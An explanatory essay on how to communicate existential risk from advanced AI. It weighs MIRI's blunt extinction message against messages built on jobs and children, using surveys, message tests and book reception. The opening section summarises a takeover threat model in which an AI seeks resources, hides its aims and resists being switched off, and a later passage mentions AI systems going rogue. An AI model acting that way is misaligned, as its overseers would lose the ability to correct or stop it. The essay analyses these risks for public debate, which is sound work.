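# How to communicate existential risk from advanced AI to the public: messages, fiction and channels

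## What outreach on AI risk is meant to achieve

Existential risk from advanced AI is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human control. Many of the people who build these systems take it seriously. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Experts disagree widely about the odds. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave this outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The research leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley would put the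 chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

Outreach means communication aimed at people outside the field, whether the general public or a few hundred legislators. The people who do it disagree about what to say and where to say it, in large part because they disagree about what outreach is for.

### The argument in brief

Companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, and the money and power they could gain give them strong reasons to continue. Engineers train such a system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet reliably determine what goals it has learned.

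Suppose an advanced AI system can make long plans and pursues something its developers did not intend. Money, computing power and protection against being switched off would help with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to seek them and to hide that it is doing so while people could still stop it. Once it can out-plan the humans who oversee it, they may be unable to take control back. This can happen without anyone building a malicious machine. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity?* explains the argument in plain language for lay readers and concludes that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, disaster is likely unless developers take specific countermeasures. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* sets out similar reasoning and rates it "suggestive but not watertight".

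A listener can reject the argument at several steps. Systems that learn from human writing may also absorb human values, which would weaken the step about unintended goals. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists abilities that loss of control would require, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. Computer Weekly reported that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems could not yet bring about such a scenario, and there was too little evidence to determine when they could. A slogan can state the argument's conclusion without any of its steps. How many steps an audience needs depends on what the speaker hopes the audience will do.

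### Four routes from outreach to lower risk

Voters can pressure a government to act on AI risk. This requires a great many people, but each needs to understand only a little. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis argues that ordinary people easily grasp the idea of greedy companies endangering everyone in pursuit of power. He thinks they also take small chances of disaster seriously, and cites public concern over an asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. But they don't connect the chatbots they see with a threat to humanity. Voters who make that connection can support limits on AI without knowing which limits would work.

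Officials have to know more, since they write and enforce the limits. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes four stages for policymakers: learning that serious people see a big problem, becoming convinced of it, pushing for safety measures, and pushing for them even when they stand to lose something or have to act alone. The author counts 40 current members of the US Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in every area), up from a handful in early 2023. By the same count, only about three have reached the last stage.

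Officials who worry about AI risk may also keep quiet about it, and so may the groups that advise them. The CeSIA post describes a joint submission to an international consultation by around ten civil-society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for red lines on AI. The final text named no specific risk, because its drafters worried that a high official who disagreed about one danger would dismiss the whole letter. If everyone who privately worries writes like this, a legislator who does speak of extinction looks eccentric. Outreach can therefore work without changing anyone's view of the risk, by letting worried officials see that others share the worry. The author, who runs an organisation that does such work, tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The post also treats pressure from voters and the beliefs of officials as mostly independent. That seems too simple,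 because a legislator whose constituents care about AI has less to lose by talking about it.

Outreach meant to prompt career changes needs to reach far fewer people, but in much more depth. An engineer or lawyer who moves into AI safety has to understand the argument well enough to judge which work would help. The field may not simply need more people. Applications to safety training programmes have multiplied, according to the head of CeSIA, but few jobs exist in lobbying or in carrying out policy, and American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Outreach may therefore lower the risk more by bringing in a few people who know how a ministry works than by attracting more would-be researchers.

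Donors can pay for the missing jobs if they have a view about where more money is needed. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), one donor's account, shows how much reasoning it can take to form that view. The writer had given existential risk too little weight for emotional reasons, came to rank AI as its most important source, then judged it disturbingly likely that technical research would not make superintelligent AI safe before it arrived. The writer was finally most hopeful about advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI development. A long essay can explain this reasoning but will never reach most voters, and a clip that makes a million viewers uneasy would not explain it.

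### Which audiences can still change their minds

Ruthenis describes three groups that advocates have tried to reach so far. Researchers and academics want arguments with scientific support, such as theory or experiments in which a system misbehaves. US policymakers want to see that voters or experts support a cause. Interested internet readers learn the arguments from widely shared posts. He thinks advocates have already convinced nearly everyone they could in these groups and should turn to the general public, most of whom hardly have an opinion yet. He bases this on a distinction between persuasion, which gives people new beliefs or changes old ones, and framing, which means choosing which aspect of a subject to emphasize. On his reading of the research, persuasion works poorly with people who know a subject well and works best the first time anyone tries it, while framing works better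 with knowledgeable people.

His claim about researchers has some support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and had them read short pieces on AI safety. They mostly liked the pieces, and an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell did best. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. A single short reading is a weak test, though, and experimental results could still persuade experts whom an article does not. One reply to Ruthenis's post objects that machine-learning researchers revise their views on these questions all the time, and that experiments will tell them more as the systems they study come to resemble the dangerous ones.

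Ruthenis is probably wrong about policymakers, at least outside the US administration of early 2025, whose leading figures he thought had settled their views. The head of CeSIA estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. That estimate comes from personal experience and nobody has checked it, but if it is even roughly right, advocates are unlikely to have run out of policymakers to persuade. The growing number of members of Congress who speak up about the risk is further evidence against his view, although news about AI may have done more than advocates to cause it.

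### Awareness, concern, salience and action

Suppose a nurse has watched a television interview with a worried AI scientist. She is aware that some experts fear extinction. When a pollster asks how worried she is, she answers "very", which shows concern. The pollster then asks, without listing options, which issues will decide her vote, and she talks about rent and hospital staffing. AI has no salience for her, because it isn't among the issues she brings up herself. She has also taken no action, such as writing to a legislator or giving money to a campaign on the subject.

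A campaign that reports her answer to the first two questions as a success tells its funders nothing about the other two. Her case is common, since AI barely appears in most polls that ask people for their top issues, even as concern rises among people who are asked about AI directly. This gap is decisive for the voters' route, because a politician loses nothing by ignoring a worry that doesn't affect votes. Salience across the population hardly matters for the careers route. A few hundred people acting on the argument would be a large result in a field where about 500 people work on governance, by the CeSIA post's figures.

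Climate campaigners have also faced the gap between attitudes and action. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar et al., 2026) tested ten messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. The messages were short, and Americans had heard about climate change for decades, so a first encounter with AI risk might shift opinion more. Even then, donations probably would not follow by themselves.

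### How to tell whether a message worked

The easiest way to measure a talk's effect is to ask the audience the same questions before and after it. Kestin and Soares did this at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising counterarguments. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the risk if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

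Self-selection limits what anyone can conclude from this. People who attend a talk about extinction differ from people who do not, and this audience's median estimate before the talk was already ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023 (who answered without the assumption about unimpeded companies). Before the talk, 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, so that figure could not rise much. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how answers would have changed after a talk on another subject. The audience also answered minutes after hearing the speaker, and may have felt some pressure to agree with him even in an anonymous poll. The speaker was one of the two people who wrote up the results.

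Of the 15 people in the audience who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The groups are tiny, but the pattern fits Ruthenis's claim that persuasion works best on newcomers.

A randomised comparison deals with most of these problems. Researchers recruit people who did not come for the message, randomly choose who sees it, and compare them with people who saw something else or nothing. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the message. It may not last, however, because participants may forget what they read or encounter opposing arguments the following week. Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want.

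Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, measured how much of a message's immediate effect lasts. He ran 18 randomised experiments on political subjects such as gun control, free trade and the minimum wage, then surveyed the participants again about 10 days later. On average, 44% of the initial effect remained. He had chosen several of the experiments because the original studies found large immediate effects, so the figure describes messages that worked initially.

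Messages varied widely around this average, and Coppock offers a simple model to explain why. In the model, a person's answer is a weighted sum of considerations, say 0.5*A* + 0.2*B*. A frame increases the weight on one consideration, giving 0.8*A* + 0.2*B*. New information adds a consideration, giving 0.5*A* + 0.2*B* + 0.3*C*. Both raise the answer at once, but Coppock expected the weights to revert sooner than people lose a consideration they have acquired. Messages that he predicted would fade kept 18% of their effect, while the mainly informative ones that he predicted would last kept 58%. Newspaper opinion pieces kept 52% after 10 days and 50% after 30. A message that told people what economists agree on kept only 15%. The effects of campaigns that rely on lists of eminent signatories may also fade quickly, though one experiment about economists can't establish this for AI.

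Other studies found steeper losses. In *Knowledge Persists, Opinions Drift*, a three-wave experiment on the American health-care law of 2010, people remembered the facts they had learned, but their opinions drifted back within a few weeks. If the same happened with AI risk, the nurse might remember for months that engineers cannot fully explain how their AI systems work, but feel no more worried than before.

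Repeating a message slows the loss of its persuasive effect for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a 2025 preprint, followed 2,588 people who received either one or three messages about climate change. A week later, 32% of the effect remained among those who received one message and 83% among those who received three. The extra messages did not increase the initial effect, and after eight weeks the groups had converged, with 6 to 8% of participants still persuaded. This only partly supports the CeSIA post's claim that repetition is how anyone gets convinced, but three messages from one survey are a poor test of what happens when a minister hears the same warning from independent people over a year. In outreach to the general public, an organiser who wants people to call legislators can ask them to do so on the day they see the message, but one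 who wants voters to remember AI at an election next year has to keep paying to remind them.

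## The case for stating the extinction risk plainly

An organisation that plans to repeat a message for years needs one it can stand behind for that long. MIRI chose the plain extinction message, which starts with the claim that advanced AI could kill everyone. After two decades spent mainly on technical research into making such systems safe, it turned to policy and communication. MIRI explained in a 2024 update on its mission that it now thought the research very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have made many groups more willing to discuss extinction. In September 2025 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is the closest thing so far to a full-scale test of plain speech about AI risk, although nobody designed it as an experiment.

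### Why MIRI rejected diplomacy

MIRI is blunt because it wants the major powers to take a drastic step and shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Legislators usually work by compromise, and in its 2024 communications strategy MIRI worries that compromise would weaken a shutdown until it was useless. A carbon tax at half the proposed rate still cuts some emissions, but MIRI thinks a half-enforced ban on superintelligence would save nobody, because a single project that evaded it would be enough to cause extinction. It therefore expects officials to pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand for themselves that building such a system would kill everyone, including their own children. Meanwhile, it asks for an "off-switch", the agreements and controls that would let governments halt development later.

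Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic by staying inside the Overton window (the range of positions people can take without seeming extreme), building up credibility and not risking it by seeming weird. MIRI answered that plenty of organisations already worked that way, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It also thought audiences were numb to political performance and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Above all, it doubted that a softened message would ever persuade anyone to take such drastic measures. MIRI wrote in its strategy, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." It expected some people to discount what it said or stop inviting it, and accepted this in exchange for a reputation for straight talk.

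The strategy puts policymakers and their staff first, followed by their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the voters they answer to. MIRI also keeps writing for technical readers, partly because they can hold its arguments to a high standard. It imagines a newcomer who hears about the risk on a talk show, looks up a book or website that explains it properly, and then subscribes to something that regularly covers it. Subscribing matters if persuasion fades as quickly as the experiments on political messages suggest.

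MIRI's communications team speaks bluntly, but its work is still slow. A team member writes in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that "respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not", and attributes six months of disappointing output to the effort the team puts into getting things right.

Not everyone has to be blunt. If nobody is stating the extinction risk in public, one organisation can do so while the others go on negotiating. Soares has since gone further, arguing that the others are probably doing harm.

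### Softened messages and softened laws

He makes this argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written a few months before the book came out. He says that a speaker who is visibly embarrassed to bring up extinction teaches listeners that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. Speakers are more likely to get a serious hearing if they treat extinction as an obvious threat and mention that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies are worried too. Advocates who expect a bad reaction may be mistaking their own discomfort for evidence about the audience.

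Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what really worried them. The boldest answer was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. The official then raised the worry that AI would improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and said this could start in as little as three years. The guests had softened their message for someone who was already more alarmed than they were willing to sound. This is one anecdote about an unnamed person, and some of Soares's critics suggest that such officials merely say what they think their supporters want to hear.

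The history of SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, is easier to check. Soares advised its drafters, some of them friends of his, to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction and that preventing this would take strong rules. By his account, the first drafts were very weak, the legislature removed most of what force they had, and the bill was then vetoed. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law, but Soares concluded that politicians had never understood its purpose. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would set America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both are complaints about regulating a normal industry. Soares thinks the bill invited such complaints by asking for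 so little, because people who truly expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners find that mismatch "fishy".

This explains well how a softened message could fail, but the episode cannot confirm it because nobody introduced the blunt version of the bill to compare with the mild one. Soares concedes that he and his friend each read the events as support for what they already believed.

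A later remark by Vance is more awkward for MIRI than Soares allows. After Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares takes this as a good sign, since Vance was at least engaging with the real issue. But MIRI's strategy assumes that officials who grasp the danger will act on it, and Vance, who grasped some of it, still had a reason not to pause. Anyone who states the extinction risk plainly would also need to say how to deal with China, which is one reason MIRI asks for an international agreement rather than a halt by the US alone.

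Advocates of plain speech also expect it to spread, since each person who speaks openly makes it easier for the next. Events in 2026 fit that expectation. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he publicly urged employees of AI companies to consider whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions" (Fortune, 2026). That autumn, MIRI listed his resignation alongside calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees. But the same list includes a series of incidents in which AI systems went rogue, which could have prompted people to speak up even if no one else had done so first.

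### What moderates are trying to protect

Most people who work on AI safety are less certain than MIRI. Many put the chance of AI turning against humanity at something like 5, 15 or 30%, and also worry about what the world would lose by delaying a useful technology. They favour transparency rules for AI companies, support for the more careful developers, and research into how AI systems come to have goals. This agenda depends on companies giving outsiders access to their systems, universities hiring people who study the problem, and ministries staying in contact. Moderates think cautious language preserves these relationships, so that people in a position to act will listen if clearer signs of danger appear later.

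Soares's charge of cowardice applies to people who believe one thing and say another, not to someone who says 15% and means it. If that person said "everyone dies", they would be exaggerating, and would damage the trust that MIRI hopes to earn through honesty. But someone who believes there is a 15% chance of catastrophe and talks to legislators only about annual reports is leaving out the most important thing they believe. Much of the quarrel would disappear if moderates stated their odds as plainly as MIRI does.

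Part of the disagreement would remain, because the two camps also disagree about what persuades people. Moderates think moderation keeps people willing to engage with them, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing. Some communicators add that talk of death makes people defensive. Each camp thinks the view it sincerely holds is also the most persuasive message, which is a good reason to distrust both camps' judgement until someone tests it.

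Soares tries to narrow the disagreement by separating content from tone. He wants advocates to be braver about what they say, but agrees that arrogance and overconfidence can annoy people and cause a backlash. In practice, content and tone are difficult to separate, because anyone who thinks the odds of extinction are low will hear a claim of near-certainty as overconfident, however politely the speaker makes it.

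### The book as a trial

Soares, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, described *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a concise book of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. Private meetings with elected officials in Washington had persuaded him that the time was right. The aim was to push the subject into the mainstream through the book and its publicity, since far more people hear an author interviewed than read the book.

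The title suits that aim, because someone who only glimpses the cover still gets the message. It is also more careful than it looks, because its claim is conditional and implies a remedy, which is that nobody should build it. The full version inside the book limits the claim to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding, a qualification that doesn't fit on a cover. Wikipedia's article on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the American subtitle as *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* and the British one as *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. The British subtitle is gentler, but nobody seems to have used the difference to compare how the two versions did.

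Endorsements mattered more than usual for this book because its title makes people wonder whether the authors are cranks. Soares, writing for MIRI, says they approached about seven national-security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said he or she had no time. People they had a distant personal connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, mostly responded well too. Cold emails to very famous people got few replies. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some of the officials praised the book privately.

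This is better evidence than a list of admirers alone, because it includes the refusals. It shows that respectable people outside the field will endorse a book with an extremely blunt title, which many advocates had doubted. It is weaker evidence that they agree with the book. Several of the quotations in MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* are more guarded than the book itself. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls it a thought-provoking scenario that helps to bring out critical risks. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommends it for understanding why many people consider superintelligence uniquely risky. The security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed it two years after writing that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, so either the book changed his mind or he thought people should read it anyway.

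The book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction, and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *iabied is on the nyt bestseller list*. Neither that post nor the fundraising appeal that MIRI (2025) published late in the year gives sales figures, and a rank only shows how a book did against others in the same week. People who needed no persuading also helped raise the rank, because pre-orders count towards the first week's sales and Soares had asked existing supporters to place them for this reason. Translations are a slightly better sign of wider demand, because foreign publishers have to expect local readers. By June 2026 the book was available in seven other languages, including Spanish, Japanese and Korean, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

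The New Yorker put the book on its list of the year's best so far, but MIRI acknowledges that journalists' reactions were often polarised, with some calling it a must-read and others dismissing it. Critics who knew the subject mostly criticised the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, treat the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, and write that its title leads a reader to expect a book full of evidence. Clara Collier, in *Asterisk* magazine, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent. She objected that their conclusions had not changed since 2008, although the technology had changed completely, and that systems trained on human text might pick up human values. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on a particular kind of AI,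 and that the point about human text is answered at length in the book's online supplement.

A gentler book would have met the same objections, but this one's title raises the standard of proof. A reader who thinks the book shows only a serious chance of catastrophe can fairly say that it fails to prove the claim in its title. MIRI's candour about remedies also made it easier to attack. The book proposes a treaty and close monitoring of AI chips, enforced as a last resort by military strikes on data centres in countries that refuse to comply. This resembles the usual logic of arms control, but hostile critics could reduce the whole proposal to a plan for starting wars.

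Before the book was published, Soares saw a real chance that politicians, journalists and ordinary people would be taking extinction-level dangers seriously by the end of 2025. Near the end of that year, MIRI wrote that it was early to assess the book's impact with confidence. Interviews with the authors had drawn millions of views, conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year before, and several members of Congress had said that the book influenced their thinking. The book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned, as MIRI had expected.

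These are impressions from people who badly wanted the book to work. In the same appeal, MIRI says it still needs to hire someone to measure which messages and arguments are effective. When a reader asked in the comments which of its projects had been big successes and how it could tell, an employee answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk". The book may well have been a success, but MIRI had not planned beforehand to test this, for instance by surveying a podcast's listeners before and after an interview and comparing them with listeners of a similar show.

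Politicians have become more willing to talk about the risk in public. In 2025 Soares complained that members of Congress who praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in private would not endorse it publicly. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on "the existential threat of AI", where he said that the Senate had not seriously discussed it. MIRI predicted a change in this direction, but AI itself advanced so much in those months that nobody can say how much of the change the book caused.

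### What the Harvard audience can and cannot show

The survey at Soares's Harvard lecture comes closer to a measurement. The mean estimate of the risk rose by about 6 points overall, but the change depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject. Kestin and Soares report a mean increase of 12 points among the 15 who had heard only a little, 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Among the ten self-described experts, the mean fell by 4 points.

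The fall among experts comes from two people, and it would take only each of them moving down one answer band (20 points in the middle of the scale) to produce it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments Kestin raised, such as the possibility that a system trained on human writing will be better at interpreting human values. That is plausible, and would mean that a plain message persuades informed listeners less when somebody competent argues back, but two people are far too few to establish it.

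The pattern among newcomers is firmer, but the survey asked people only after the event how much they had known about the subject beforehand. An hour of discussion could change that answer, since someone who has just learned how much there is to know may decide they had known little. People's confidence in their estimates also rose, most of all among those who knew least. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs, but an hour with a fluent speaker can also leave listeners surer than the arguments justify.

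The results also exclude forty attendees who answered the first survey but not the second, some of whom may have left because the talk did not impress them. The organisers had publicised the talk mainly to Harvard's arts and sciences community and a bookshop's mailing list, which adds to the self-selection problem.

Even a perfect version of this survey couldn't settle the dispute between MIRI and the moderates, because nobody at Harvard heard a softer talk. To settle it, one speaker would have to give blunt and moderate versions of the talk to randomly assigned audiences, who would be surveyed a second time a month later. The event does show that a blunt case, even when challenged at length, didn't drive away a sympathetic audience.

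Kestin and Soares cite a poll that is better evidence of what the wider public thinks, because its respondents had not signed up for a lecture on the subject. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort and may change nothing, but the result makes it hard to argue that ordinary people find the idea too outlandish to discuss. Harvard undergraduates were more sceptical, with only about 40% agreeing with the same statement in 2024.

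### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Some critics object that the plain message, even if it persuades, makes it a little easier for people to keep causing harm with today's AI. AI systems already discriminate against people and spread misinformation, and newspapers and legislatures have limited time. Extinction is a more dramatic subject than biased software, so it may draw attention away from these harms. AI companies might even welcome this, because rules for hypothetical future systems would not restrict their current products.

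The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in a study published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. They then measured how concerned people were about different dangers.

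Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. If worrying about extinction made people worry much less about discrimination, samples of this size should have shown it. So the objection seems wrong about how headlines affect the people who read them.

Talk of extinction could still draw institutions' attention away from present harms. Survey respondents can be very worried about everything at once, but a newspaper has one front page and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Hoes and Gilardi chose what their participants read, so their study cannot show what editors would have printed instead or which bill a legislator would have taken up. Alarm about extinction might even increase coverage of present harms, if it draws reporters to AI who then find stories about them. To find out, researchers would need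 to count articles and hearings on both subjects before and after a surge of extinction talk, such as the one that followed the experts' statement in May 2023. Until someone does that, an advocate who gets a single meeting with a legislator should assume that time spent on one danger leaves less for the other.

Participants in the experiments were much more concerned about the immediate harms of AI than about existential risk. This result is less favorable to MIRI's approach, because a speaker who opens with extinction starts with the danger that concerns people less. MIRI now makes some allowance for this with AI StopWatch, a daily news service launched in 2026 that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who have never thought about existential risk will be more inclined to consider its views on it after reading its honest opinions on other AI issues.

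## The case for starting from jobs, children and other present concerns

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) go much further than MIRI does with AI StopWatch and advise campaigners not to open with extinction at all. They accept that advanced AI could cause extinction, but they think a message that starts from harms people already know could get voters to demand protection, while talk of extinction won't. All four authors have a professional interest in campaigning. Two work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

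### A worried public with other priorities

In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. When the public gives an issue such low priority, officials and lobbyists mostly decide policy among themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues expect AI companies to benefit from that.

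They also noticed that women and people on lower incomes worried more about AI. In their interpretation, most people see AI as one more part of an economy that makes life harder and less secure, and that nobody asked them about. A campaign about jobs can draw on this existing resentment instead of having to create a new worry, as a campaign about extinction must.

They point out that three years of prominent extinction warnings did not produce a mass movement. In polls, about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, but that share showed no clear growth. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the experts' statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose sharply only in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, and the subsequent lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot.

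The search figures are weak evidence, as Trippenbach and colleagues partly concede, because someone alarmed by a scientist's warning may well look up the scientist rather than type "AI extinction". The lack of a mass movement is also weak evidence, because newspapers ran plenty of stories about AI and jobs in those years and none formed around those either. The polls do show a gap between how concerned people are about AI and how salient the issue is to them, and both kinds of message have to close it.

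### Why people might turn away from extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. They admit that they inferred all three from research on other subjects, without direct experiments on AI.

The case for starting from present concerns begins with fear of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and self-esteem. Someone who hears that everyone will die might therefore dismiss the speaker to get rid of the thought. In a classic experiment, some participants wrote about their own death and others about watching television. Those who had written about death then showed a stronger preference for an author who praised their country over one who criticised it.

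*Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated this experiment at 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions, and could not reproduce the effect even when the original researchers helped with the design. Defenders of the theory replied that the project had counted data from laboratories with too few participants. Even if they are right, a preference for a patriotic essay is weak evidence that people would reject a warning about technology.

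Experiments on AI itself don't show the predicted defensiveness either. Hoes and Gilardi at the University of Zurich found that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it. In the self-selected Harvard audience surveyed by Kestin and Soares, the share who called the risk a global priority rose slightly, to 96%. Neither study rules out the possibility that people would simply avoid the message. Participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them, but someone on a phone can scroll past a headline about death.

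The claim that people underestimate exponential growth has much better support. Suppose the length of the tasks an AI system can handle doubles every four months. After three years it has doubled nine times, so the tasks are 512 times as long. Someone who expects every four months to add the same amount as the first four will predict tasks only ten times as long. Psychologists have documented errors like this since the 1970s, including among highly educated people who know about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why *AI 2027*, the scenario that J.D. Vance read, feels unrealistic to most people.

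But people can partly correct this error. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that Americans became more willing to accept restrictions once they were helped to see how fast the virus was spreading. That is a reason to explain better how fast AI is advancing. A campaign about jobs would need the same explanation if it warned of losses that haven't happened yet.

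Finally, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people don't engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They cite the self-reference effect, a finding from many psychology experiments that people remember information better if they have related it to themselves. The effect concerns memory, and they stretch it to cover whether people accept a claim and act on it. This is plausible, since a parent can picture losing a child far more easily than a takeover by machines.

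Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, because it was also an abstract threat to everyone and yet it mobilised people, with some help from the 1983 television film *The Day After*. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory hard to test, because someone looking for a link to personal experience can find one in almost any successful campaign.

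### How the message test worked

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the strongest and the weakest.

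Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It prevents people from rating everything as very important. It is also efficient, because picking the top and bottom messages from a set of four settles five of the six possible pairs. The top message ranks above the other three, and the middle two rank above the bottom one.

When people see four messages and pick the strongest and the weakest, the simplest way to score a message is to take the number who picked it as strongest, subtract the number who picked it as weakest, and divide the result by the number who saw it.

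| Message | Picked as strongest | Picked as weakest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = +0.4 |
| Children | 4 | 1 | (4 − 1) / 10 = +0.3 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) / 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5 | (0 − 5) / 10 = −0.5 |

These invented scores would add up to zero whatever the ten people chose. Extinction could score −0.5 whether all ten would sign a petition after reading any one of the messages or none of them would ever sign anything. A campaigner can use MaxDiff to learn which of several messages people prefer, but not whether any of them is good enough.

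In the real survey, jobs had the highest average score, followed by children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, which suggests that almost any wording on that theme would work. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. In the detailed results, existential risk was last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's summary it came last in every group.

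### What the ranking leaves out

Respondents in this survey guessed what would move them, which people often judge poorly, and the survey did not measure actions such as signing a petition or calling a representative. In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of them as a political matter. Many felt it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who feels that way could pick the jobs message in all 15 questions and then retrain rather than take political action.

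The survey also didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. A message about job losses may do best because people already agree with it, in which case they would learn nothing from it. MIRI wants to change beliefs, so a message that most people find unconvincing at first could still be the right one if it becomes more convincing once explained.

Trippenbach and colleagues kept all the messages to a similar length so that the comparison would be fair, but a short message about extinction has to leave out the argument for it. A message about job loss needs less explanation because everyone already knows how a person loses a job. The study also tested only three sentences about extinction, a small sample of the ways to talk about it. The mental health theme shows how much a single wording can matter. One of its messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real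 anymore", did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero.

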